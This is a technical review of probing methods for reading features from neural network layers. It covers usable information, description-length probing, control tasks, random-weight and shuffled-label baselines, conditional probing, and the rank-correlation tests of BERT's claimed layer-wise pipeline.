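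Even across the whole frontier of accuracy and complexity, fastText often looked as good as BERT or better on the easy tasks of labelling parts of speech and grammatical relations. BERT did much better on a harder task, parsing the full sentence. "Pareto Probing" therefore attributes the problem to the tasks as much as to the probes. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the trade-off ignores what the researcher wants to know. Someone who only needs to detect a feature has no reason to give up accuracy for simplicity, but a researcher who claims that the feature lies along a straight line in activation space has to use a linear probe to test that claim.

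### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that makes the probe's limits explicit. Choose a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, the set of models the observer may use, such as all linear classifiers. The family must let the observer ignore the input and always give the same answer, which a linear classifier does by setting its weights to zero. Then define

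$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that models in the family $\mathcal V$ can approach when given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the lowest they can approach with no input. The second minus the first is the *usable information*, or $\mathcal V$-information. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ contains only linear predictions of a numerical target, with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, it is $R^2$ multiplied by the target's variance.

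In the XOR network, the loss without any input is 1 bit, the same as for guessing a fair coin flip. At layer 0, the best linear probe trained on this loss has all its weights at zero, because any weight that lowers the loss on one of the four cases raises it at least as much on another. The probe therefore always predicts a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit and the usable information is 0, although a linear threshold could still classify three of the four cases correctly. At layer 1, the probe can use the score $c\,(x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{AND} - \tfrac12)$. Its loss approaches 0 as $c$ grows, so the usable information is 1 bit, even though both layers have the same mutual information with the label.

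Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. An intercepted message in a breakable code has as much Shannon information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, but nobody can use it before decryption. They describe usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, says that such a gain doesn't violate the inequality, because processing creates no new information. The two descriptions are compatible, since the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information and usable information doesn't obey it. Xu and colleagues see gains in usable information as consistent with the idea that deep networks extract hierarchies of progressively more informative features. This is fairly weak evidence for that idea, because usable information also rises with depth in some untrained networks, such as Alain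 and Bengio's digit network with random weights.

The definition also makes clear that "feature $Y$ emerges at layer 6" is an incomplete sentence without "for family $\mathcal V$". Suppose a larger family $\mathcal V'$ contains every model that first imitates the network's next layer and then applies a probe from $\mathcal V$. If both families can guess equally well without input, then

$$I_{\mathcal V'}(h_\ell \to Y) \ge I_{\mathcal V}(h_{\ell+1} \to Y)$$

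so whatever the small probe finds at one layer, the large one finds at least a layer earlier. If every feature moved down by the same amount, the order would survive. But a network might compute a complicated function in its first two wide layers and the XOR of two inputs only in its third. A linear probe would find the complicated function first. A probe with a few hidden units would find the XOR in the raw input and would still have to wait for the other. With a change of probe, the order reverses.

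In a transformer, a probe that reads one token's vector can't imitate attention, so extra capacity doesn't help it use information from other words that the vector doesn't yet contain. If features appear in a certain order across layers because some depend on more distant words, as may be the case for much of the BERT pipeline, that order is probably less sensitive to the probe's power than one that comes from the number of nonlinear steps each feature needs.

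### Measuring the effort in bits

Accuracy doesn't show whether a probe needed 100 examples or 100,000 to learn a rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this effort as well. They imagine that Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also account for the probe.

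Their *online code* gets around this by having both of them train the probe as they go. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels with no model, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both train the same probe, from the same random starting point, on what Bob now has. Alice uses it to encode the next block, both retrain on everything so far, and so on up to $t_S = n$, the whole dataset:

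$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Say there are 1,000 words and four possible tags, and Alice sends the tags in blocks that end at words 100, 200, 400 and 1,000. The first block takes 200 bits. If a probe on layer 5 has average losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25 bits per word on the next three blocks, they take 100, 100 and 150 bits, for a total of 550. A probe on layer 9 might have losses of 1.6, 1.2 and 0.25. Its final loss is the same, but its total is 750 bits because it needed more examples to reach that loss.

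Voita and Titov also used a *variational code*, in which Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights that need little precision. This code penalises large probes rather than probes that need many examples. The two codes agreed in their experiments, and Voita and Titov concluded that needing few examples and needing only a small probe both reflect the strength of the regularity that connects activations to labels.

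"Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length" (Voita and Titov, 2020) tested ELMo, an older language model, on about 950,000 words labeled with 45 part-of-speech tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Sending the tags without a model, treating all 45 as equally likely, would take about 5,100 kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy | Online code length (kilobits) | Compression compared with no model |
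|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 173 | 29.5 times |
| 1 | 97.5% | 96 | 53.1 times |
| 2 | 97.3% | 115 | 44.3 times |

Probes on layers 1 and 2 had nearly the same accuracy, but the code length for layer 2 was 20% longer, so part of speech is harder to learn from that layer. Code lengths were stable across ten combinations of probe depth and width, while accuracy varied. This stability helps when comparing layers, because the choice of probe size is otherwise hard to defend.

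Description length still depends on the choice of probe. Pimentel and colleagues argue in *Pareto Probing* that it depends on the prior, the assumption about which weights take few bits to send, and that a researcher can rig the prior to favour a particular probe. The online code has no explicit prior, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on an architecture and a training procedure, and a probe that learns some kinds of rule faster than others will give those rules shorter codes.

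### What can the next layer read?

One principled way to choose a probe's power is to match it to whatever reads the layer inside the network. If later layers can use only linearly readable information, the probe should be linear. Ivanova and colleagues report that many neuroscientists justify linear decoders this way, as the most faithful model of what a downstream brain region can pick up. Their paper considers a linear decoder a reasonable proxy that sometimes fails, because real neurons do nonlinear computation in their dendrites and nearly all the steps between layers in language networks are nonlinear. Saphra and Lopez add that training mostly doesn't aim to make information linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect linear separability.

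Whether the objection holds depends on what "read" means. A linear probe models a single unit in the next layer fairly well, since both start with a weighted sum, as does an attention module. But the whole block of nonlinear units in a transformer layer takes many weighted sums, applies a nonlinear function to each, and adds up the results, so it works like a probe with a hidden layer. In the XOR network, the layer after layer 0 can produce the XOR if another layer follows to do the subtraction.

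The single-unit version seems more useful for a claim about stages, which has to distinguish features that a layer has already computed from features that a later layer could still compute. A probe as powerful as the next layer merges the two. However, a linear probe misses features that the network stores nonlinearly, even if later layers use them. When a linear probe fails, the layer may not have computed the feature, or it may store the feature nonlinearly.

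### Word identity and inflection in 25 language models

In the 2026 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani trained two kinds of probe to predict a word's *lemma*, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and its *inflection*, such as past tense or plural. One kind was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 64 units. They trained both at every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in six languages.

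Inflection was easy to read everywhere. On English, the linear probe's accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.98 at every listed depth in every model. Its accuracy on the lemma fell with depth, as in these four models (English, by position in the network).

| Model | Probe | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | linear | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| | 64 hidden units | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
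| BERT-Base | linear | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| | 64 hidden units | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3-8B | linear | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| | 64 hidden units | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-6.9B | linear | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | 64 hidden units | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

In BERT, the nonlinear probe's advantage over the linear probe grows from 0.05 at the start of the network to 0.16 three quarters of the way through. This fits Li and Subramani's interpretation that the lemma is encoded less linearly with depth, so some of what the linear probe loses is still present in another form. In their English results, the nonlinear probe outperforms the linear one at the midpoint of the network in 18 of the 20 models. At the last layer, however, the linear probe does better in 13 of the 20, and both probes score about 0.3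 in DeBERTa.

A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units can do worse than a linear one because it isn't strictly more powerful. It has to compress thousands of activations into 64 numbers before choosing among a very large number of lemmas, and a linear probe has no such bottleneck. Li and Subramani also fitted the two differently, solving the linear probe exactly and training the nonlinear one by gradient descent. In GPT-2 Small, the nonlinear probe's accuracy on the lemma falls to 0.075 at the last layer, where the linear probe gets 0.53. That looks much more like a failed training run than a fact about GPT-2. The comparison therefore combines at least three differences, in the shape of the rule, the width, and the training, and only the first is about how the network stores the lemma.

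The lemma also has far more possible values than inflection, and rare words cause most of the errors, so Li and Subramani note that difficulty might explain part of the contrast. Their control tasks suggest that much of the accuracy on the lemma comes from memorising words. Still, the basic pattern holds for both probes in most models, and it fits poorly with the idea that features appear one after another. A word's identity, its simplest property, is present at the start and gradually gets harder to read, while its grammatical form stays about as easy to read throughout.

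A probe's training can matter as much as its size. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model's failed attempts at mathematics problems. They compared attempts that one bad step had made unrecoverable with attempts that stayed recoverable throughout, using two probes trained on activations from the same two layers. The first probe, trained on whether the final answer was right, scored a random unrecoverable attempt higher than a random recoverable one 76% of the time. The second, trained on how often fresh continuations of wrong attempts succeeded, did so 40% of the time. The probes differed in several aspects of training besides their labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause of the reversal, but the ranking depended on the probe's training as well as on the activations.

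### A ladder of decoders

A cleaner test of capacity would use a series of probes in which each one contains the one before. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) built such a series in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, but used it to measure how much of a layer's own input a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output, rather than to predict a labelled feature. This gives a fairly direct view of how much information each layer discards.

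They studied nine image classifiers. For each layer, they took small patches of the input that the layer's filters read, computed the layer's output for each patch, and trained a decoder to reconstruct the patch from that output. The score is $R^2$, the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers on images it hasn't seen. The simplest decoder is linear and solved exactly. The more powerful decoders add a hidden layer 1, 4 or 16 times as wide as the layer's output. Each starts as a copy of the linear solution with the hidden layer's contribution switched off, so training can only improve on that solution, at least on the training data.

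In seven of the nine networks, recoverability with the linear decoder fell from about 1.0 at the first layer with filters wider than one pixel to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last such layer. The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer compresses its input, which Spiridonov and colleagues measured by comparing the number of directions that hold 98% of the input's variance with the number of output channels. Depth predicted recoverability well in networks that repeat one type of layer, but poorly in networks like ResNet50 that alternate between types. A smooth decline with depth can therefore come from the architecture's widths, without any progression from simple to abstract features.

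They then tried the whole ladder of decoders on four layers from each of five networks, each with trained weights, random weights, and weights trained specifically for reconstruction, for 60 cases. They had decided in advance to count the results as settled if going from 4 to 16 times the width changed $R^2$ by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of cases, but only 63% met that criterion. All 21 cases without a real bottleneck had levelled off, compared with 44% of the other 39. Where a layer compresses its input, widening the decoder usually keeps raising the score, so the score is only a lower bound. Some of the gain may also be spurious, since decoders trained on shuffled targets did better with width too.

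Differences between networks changed less across decoders than absolute scores did. In 18 of 20 comparisons, the linear decoder and the widest one gave the same result for whether trained or random weights preserved more of the input, and the size of the difference typically changed by about 0.01. For layer-wise probing, this suggests reporting a difference at several probe sizes and trusting it if its sign doesn't change.

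But a contrast that is stable across the ladder can still be wrong about which layer holds more information. In a separate experiment, Spiridonov and colleagues used patches of nine black-and-white pixels. There are at most 512 such patches, so they could calculate exactly how much information a layer retains. Across all the small test layers, the linear decoder's score followed the exact information fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.97 for the best possible decoder. When they compared layers trained on a labelling task with random ones, the linear decoder picked the layer with more information only 68% of the time, the decoder with a hidden layer 77%, and the best possible decoder 90%. Comparing a trained network with a random one is among the most common checks on a probe, and a weak decoder was least reliable on this comparison.

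## What controls show that a probe reads the network?

Even a probe of sensible size can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. It may have memorised each word's label, its test data may overlap with its training data, or a simple word count of the input might score as well. Each of the usual controls removes one of these explanations. Several also change the shape of the depth curve, not just its height, so they matter for claims about stages.

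### Random labels for every word

A part-of-speech probe trains on many examples of each common word. If it can identify the word from the activations, it can learn that "table" is usually a noun even if the network encodes nothing about nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how accurate a probe can become this way. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, in the proportions in which real tags occur, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Table" might be tagged as a past-tense verb everywhere. A probe can succeed on this control task only by identifying the word and memorising its tag, and its predictions for words missing from its training data are only guesses. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

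They probed both upper layers of ELMo, and an untrained network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors.

| Activations | Linear probe: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Probe with 1,000 hidden units: real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

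On layer 1, the hidden units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random ones, so nearly all of the extra capacity went into memorising. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units kept accuracy at 97.2% and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help here. A harder task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for this task attached each word to itself, to the first word or to the last, with the same choice every time that word appeared. The probe with one hidden layer learned these arbitrary rules slightly better than the real grammar (93.0% against 92.3%).

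The stronger probe also tended to mislabel "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the stronger probe picked up "plural" and "proper noun" separately and combined them itself. This would be a serious problem for a study of stages, because the network would get credit for a combination the probe made.

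Earlier studies had found part of speech easier to read from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and the accuracies in the table also favour the first layer, by 0.6 points. Selectivity favours the second layer by 5.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because layer 1 is closer to the words, so a probe can use word identity there but has to rely on something else at layer 2. They left open which layer represents part of speech better. But if they are right, some of the evidence that grammar is encoded early actually shows that later layers carry less information about word identity.

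Selectivity, though, measures only how much the probe could gain by memorising words. The linear probe on the untrained network has a selectivity of 20.6, although the layers above the word vectors have learned nothing, so the probe must be using what the word vectors already contained. This is a problem for the 2026 review by Barez and colleagues, which treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

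Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible model for the control task simply memorises each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. "Love" would always be a noun or always be a verb, so the control lacks the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a different problem. Its probe, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on the random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although it was the most selective in the paper's other tests.

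The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's own results already count against this assumption, because the same linear probe scores 75.7%, 71.2% or 65.2% on random tags depending only on which activations it gets. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the layer, and it can differ between two layers because words are easier to recognise from one of them.

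A single selectivity score is not much use in practice. Ferreira, Rozanova and colleagues (2021), in *Does My Representation Capture X?*, recommend plotting accuracy and selectivity against probe complexity, and distrusting accuracy once selectivity starts to fall. They also recommend comparing trends between layers instead of single scores, and comparing only representations of the same size, because a smaller one can reach its best accuracy with a simpler probe and so look better than it is. Voita and Titov tested their description-length method on Hewitt and Liang's data with one of the least selective probes, and argue that the method works without tuning the probe.

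### The same network with random weights

Besides control tasks, which change the labels, the other classic control is to probe an untrained network with the original labels. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a sentence one word at a time, on several tasks and probed them for part of speech. They then probed an LSTM of the same design with random, untrained weights. The table gives accuracy for their bidirectional language model, trained on 63 million sentences, and for one of two random networks. The differences are simple subtractions.

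| Probe's training data | Network | Layer 0 (word vectors) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | trained | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| | random | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| | difference | 0.4 | 3.0 | 6.4 |
| 1% of it | trained | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| | random | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| | difference | 10.6 | 20.3 | 25.6 |

When the probe trains on all the labelled data, the random network's best layer comes within about 3 points of the trained network's. With 1% of the data, its accuracy drops sharply, below that of a rule that gives each word its most common tag (81.8%). Zhang and Bowman argue that a random LSTM mixes its inputs without destroying them, so its activations still reveal the neighbouring words, and a probe with enough examples can memorise which word combinations go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the probes did better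 on the random networks than on any trained one. Training had made the networks better at grammar but worse at storing words.

Part-of-speech accuracy in the random network peaks at the first layer and drops at the second when the probe is trained on all the data, as earlier work had found in trained translation models. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the lower layer may hold this information because of how deep LSTMs are built. They also found that the first layer was better for identifying a word's immediate neighbours and the second for more distant words, most clearly in the random networks. An integration hierarchy can therefore appear without training. A transformer can reach any word in a single layer, so the finding may not carry over in the same form. Still, any study that infers learned stages from the late appearance of long-distance features should also show the curve for an untrained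 copy.

Subtracting the random network's curve from the trained network's can also mislead. The trained network's curve is flat from layer 1 to layer 2, while its advantage over the random network doubles, so the difference makes training appear to contribute most at the top. But a trained network needn't keep the information a random one has without training, and the neighbouring-word test suggests that it keeps less. The random baseline is good evidence of what the architecture and the probe can do without learning, but subtracting it is harder to justify.

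### Shuffled labels and clean splits

A probe can fit random labels when it has few examples and long activation vectors. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 100 requests for something mildly at odds with its trained values, such as a message with an unkind premise. The model responded to 42 of them by asking for clarification instead of answering. He trained a linear probe to predict which requests would get this response, using the activations at the last token of the prompt. Each vector has 8,192 numbers, so a linear probe would fit 100 examples perfectly under almost any labelling.

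He therefore scored each probe on held-out prompts and chose the strength of its penalty on large weights by a second round of cross-validation inside the training data. Because the classes were unequal in size, he reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which is 0.5 at chance. Then he shuffled the labels and reran the whole procedure 200 times at each layer. Unlike Hewitt and Liang's random tags, shuffled labels have no regularity that could carry over to new examples, so the reruns should average about 0.5, and their spread shows how far a score can move from that by luck.

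Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 on, the real score was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs (p = 1/201, or about 0.005). Every layer from 4 onward beat its shuffled runs, but the 0.63 at layer 0 may be noise.

Picking the best layer biases a probe's score upward, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high even when there is no signal. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) picked the best of 29 layers for each probe and discounted margins of about one percentage point because of a shuffled-label test.

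Shuffling labels doesn't catch leakage between training and test data. If the test set contains near-copies of training examples, the real probe can score well by recognising them. Shuffling the labels one by one breaks the link between the copies, so the shuffled probes score near chance and the real probe's inflated score looks significant. Keeping related examples on the same side of the split prevents this. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had an average of 185 activation vectors per question, one for each token of the reasoning that LLaMA 3.1 8B wrote out. Vectors from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated, so they split the data by question.

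They labeled each vector by experiment, copying it into a second run in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. If that run gave the correct answer, they marked the vector as "recovering". Averaged over 25 tasks, a linear probe predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.836, meaning it ranked a random recovering vector above a random failed one 83.6% of the time.

Earlier positions in a chain recover more often than later ones, however, so a probe might only be detecting a token's position in the chain. Mehrafarin and Konstas adapted the control task to test this. In one version, they gave every vector at a given position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by identifying the position. The probe's AUROC was 0.615. In the other, they shuffled the real labels among the vectors at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomises which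 questions succeed, and the AUROC was 0.552. Position therefore accounts for some of the original probe's score but not most of it.

The real probe failed on a causal judgement task with Qwen 2.5 7B, where it reached only 0.524, slightly below its position control. Even where the probe beat both controls, it may have done so by recognising easy questions in general, because neither control preserves the difference between easy and hard questions.

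### How much the input gives away

A network's activations depend on its input, so a probe may find some information that is available from the input alone. Kazei asked three small language models 784 factual questions and probed the last prompt token at every layer. He compared the probes with classifiers that did not use the networks' activations. The simplest used word counts, with more weight on rare words. Others used features of the question such as its length and any year it mentions, then its subject area, and finally a label for its expected difficulty.

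On Qwen3-1.7B, a probe could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a question concerned events after the model's training data ended. Classifiers using only features of the text reached 94.0–95.2%, mainly because the question names a year, so the probe's accuracy is weak evidence of self-knowledge. For predicting whether the model would answer correctly, the best layer beat the best text classifier by only 2.4 points. The gap was larger for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, at 7.4 points on Qwen and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B, but on Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, within the variation between test folds. On another set of questions, however, Llama's probe for correctness beat the text baselines by about 25 points.

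This control doesn't show which feature a probe has found. On Qwen, the refusal probe improves steadily with depth and does best at the deepest block, but it had found the word that the model was about to write. Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei passed the probe's weights through the model's output layer, the ten top-scoring tokens were all versions of "as". The result passes the control because no classifier on the question's text could find that, but the feature is much less abstract than the awareness of not knowing that someone might infer from the depth curve alone.

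Jalal-Kamali used a small network as the baseline instead of a word count. He ran the same 100 prompts through Llama 3.2 1B, which had not written any of the responses, and trained the same kind of probe on its activations. That probe reached 0.72, presumably because some prompts are more ambiguous than others and any competent model's activations reflect this. Probes on the 70B model's best layers scored about 14 points higher. Jalal-Kamali allows that part of this margin may come from the larger model representing the same prompt in more detail. The comparison also doesn't follow Ferreira and colleagues' advice to use vectors of equal size, since the small model's have only 2,048 numbers.

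The layer where the signal seems to begin depends on the baseline. The 70B model beats the shuffled-label baseline from layer 4, but at layer 20 it is only 2 points ahead of the small model. That lead is smaller than the standard error, which is about 4 points for a score near 0.74 on 100 prompts. The evidence that this particular model has settled on a response therefore starts somewhere between layers 20 and 36.

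### What a layer adds

All these baselines are subtracted from a probe's score, which can hide what a layer contributes. Suppose that 90 of every 100 words have only one possible tag and the other 10 could be a noun or a verb. A probe on the word vectors gets the 90 right and half of the rest by guessing, for 95% accuracy. A probe on a layer that encodes only the tags of the 10 ambiguous words might get 40%. That layer would score 55 points below the baseline, even though it encodes the information that context adds.

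Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, fix this by giving the baseline to both probes. One gets the word vector $B$ joined to the layer's vector $h_\ell$, the other gets $B$ joined to zeros, and the result is

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B; h_\ell]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B; 0])$$

In the example, the difference is 100 − 95 = 5 points, which is the right answer. With logarithmic loss as the measure, the difference estimates the usable information that the layer has beyond the baseline.

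Conditional probing settles part of the question that Hewitt and Liang left open about ELMo. With plain subtraction, layer 1 had 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the word vectors and layer 2 had 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, which halves layer 1's lead. In RoBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, part-of-speech information appears to decay in the later layers when measured with the usual method. Conditional probing shows that the part already available from the word vectors decays, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper. The differences between layers also shrank for grammatical relations, but stayed the same for the more abstract features, named entities and sentiment. This weakens the case for a pipeline, because part of the contrast between early and late features came from the loss of information about word identity in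 later layers.

Conditioning on word vectors removes only the information in those vectors. It doesn't separate features that tend to occur together in context, such as being a subject and being a person. Researchers usually use joint regression for that.

In a transformer there is a second reason why a layer may get credit for others' work. The residual stream carries earlier layers' output along, so a plateau like the one from layer 36 to layer 76 is what one would expect even if a single layer had done everything. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, therefore probed each layer's update,

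$$\Delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$$

which is what the layer wrote. Their features were abstract patterns such as ABBA, which could appear as "cat dog dog cat". The model saw two complete examples of a pattern and the first three words of another. They trained the probe on sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on sequences from a second with no words in common, so memorised words were of no use.

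The pattern probe's accuracy peaked in the middle layers. A probe for the identity of the last visible word did worse there, which Zhang and colleagues take as a shift from words to relations. The two probes aren't quite comparable, because the word probe stayed within one vocabulary and used compressed activations, but the pattern probe's success across vocabularies doesn't depend on that comparison.

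An update probe shows what a layer writes, but this may repeat information already in the residual stream. To test whether the layer adds new information, one could condition on $h_\ell$ when probing $h_{\ell+1}$. For a linear probe, this gives access to the same information as $h_\ell$ and the update $\Delta_\ell$ together.

### When every layer scores the same

No baseline helps if the probe's accuracy is near its ceiling everywhere. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 snapshots of OLMo-2 1B from the first 36,000 training steps on pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000, accuracy averaged about 95% over the 16 layers, and it barely changed after that. This is probably because one loaded word is enough to identify the answer, and a model learns early to represent such words differently.

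The paper's remedy is to add random noise to the activations and record how much it takes to push a trained probe's accuracy below 60%. Late layers needed roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but much of that difference comes from activation size. Typical activations grow about eightfold from early to late layers, so the same noise disturbs a late layer much less. After rescaling by each layer's typical activation size, the ratio fell to about 2. Comparisons within a layer avoid this problem. Accuracy was 0.74 or 0.75 after fine-tuning on each of three sets of texts, but the average noise needed was 5.63 after training on bare statements like "Stealing is wrong" and 6.94 and 7.38 after training on ordinary prose.

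A harder task also keeps accuracy below its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of sentences in which one mild word changes the moral meaning, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A word-count classifier still reached 0.63, because the swapped word is itself a clue. The paper's main evidence therefore comes from probes trained on three kinds of sentence and tested on a fourth that shares almost none of the swapped words. Like the change of vocabulary in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, this rules out the possibility that the probe learned a list of words, which a random split of the data can't do.

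The table lists the observed effect of each control on the depth profile in the cases above, except for grouped splits, where it lists the expected effect.

| Control | Rival explanation it removes | Effect on the depth profile |
|---|---|---|
| Random label for each word | The probe memorises words | Can reverse the order: ELMo's layer 1 leads on accuracy, layer 2 on selectivity |
| Random weights | The architecture and the probe suffice without training | An untrained LSTM already peaks at layer 1 for part of speech; its curve also depends on how much data the probe gets |
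| Shuffled labels | Luck, overfitting, choosing the best layer | Removes weak early scores, such as 0.63 at layer 0 |
| Splits that keep related examples together | The probe recognises near-copies of its training data | Should lower the curve most where copies are easiest to recognise |
| Random label for each position | The probe reads the place in the text | Little change over the three late layers tested |
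| Classifier on the text alone | The question gives the answer away | Leaves little of the correctness curve on Qwen; the late peak for refusals survives |
| Probe on a small model that wrote none of the responses | Any competent model would register the same thing about the prompt | Moves the start of the signal from layer 4 to somewhere after layer 20 |
| Conditioning on the word vectors | Word identity fades with depth | Part of speech lasts into deeper layers; entities and sentiment don't change |
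| Probing a layer's update | Earlier layers did the work | Replaces a plateau with a peak where layers write the feature |
| Noise scaled to activation size | Later layers only have larger activations | Shrinks the late layers' advantage in robustness from 7–15 times to about 2 |

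## Does the reported order of features across layers hold up?

Most of the controls so far correct the depth curve of one feature at a time. To claim that BERT works like a pipeline, researchers must also reduce each feature's curve to a single position in the network and check whether the positions follow the expected order. The two founding studies of BERT did this check by eye. Niu and colleagues redid it with statistics in 2022 and found problems in both steps.

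### Counting pairs of tasks

To test the order that Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah had reported, Niu and colleagues gave the surface tasks rank 1, the syntactic tasks rank 2 and the semantic tasks rank 3, and compared these ranks with the layer at which each task's probe did best. Their measure was Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that works by counting pairs of tasks:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{n_p\, n_\ell}}$$

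$C$ is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings, and $D$ is the number ordered in opposite ways. $n_p$ is the number of pairs with different pipeline ranks, and $n_\ell$ is the number that peak at different layers. A value near 1 means close agreement, and 0 means no agreement.

Across all ten tasks, $C$ is 24 and $D$ is 3, so τ = 21/√(31 × 40) = 0.596, a moderate correlation. But 16 of the 24 agreeing pairs include one of the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content, which peak at layers 3 and 4, before all the others. The table compares the three syntactic tasks (rows) with the five semantic ones (columns) and gives each task's best layer in brackets. "Yes" means the semantic task peaks later, as the pipeline predicts.

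| | Tense (9) | Subject number (6) | Object number (7) | Replaced word (12) | Clause order (9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree depth (6) | yes | tie | yes | yes | yes |
| Top-level phrases (7) | yes | no | tie | yes | yes |
| Swapped words (9) | tie | no | no | yes | tie |

This puts eight pairs in the predicted order, three in the opposite order and four in ties, so τ drops to 5/√(15 × 23) = 0.269. Niu and colleagues also gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. With no ties left, eight of the 15 pairs follow the pipeline and seven go against it, τ is 0.049, and only the surface tasks are separate from the rest.

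Even 0.269 depends on differences too small to mean much. Niu and colleagues point out that probe accuracy for tense varies by at most 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11. If tense had peaked at layer 6 instead of layer 9, the same formula would give about 0.05. An accuracy of 90% measured on 10,000 sentences has a standard error of 0.3 points, though differences between layers are somewhat less noisy because every layer gets the same sentences. With a curve this flat, the location of the peak is close to arbitrary. Listing every layer within a stated margin of the best would be more informative, and for tense that list would include at least layers 6 to 11.

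Whether a curve is flat can also depend on the probe. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, inflection was about equally readable at every layer, whether or not the probe had a hidden layer. In an earlier version of the study, Li and Subramani also trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Their scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.90 and declined toward the later layers. Someone using only random forests would report that inflection is an early-layer feature.

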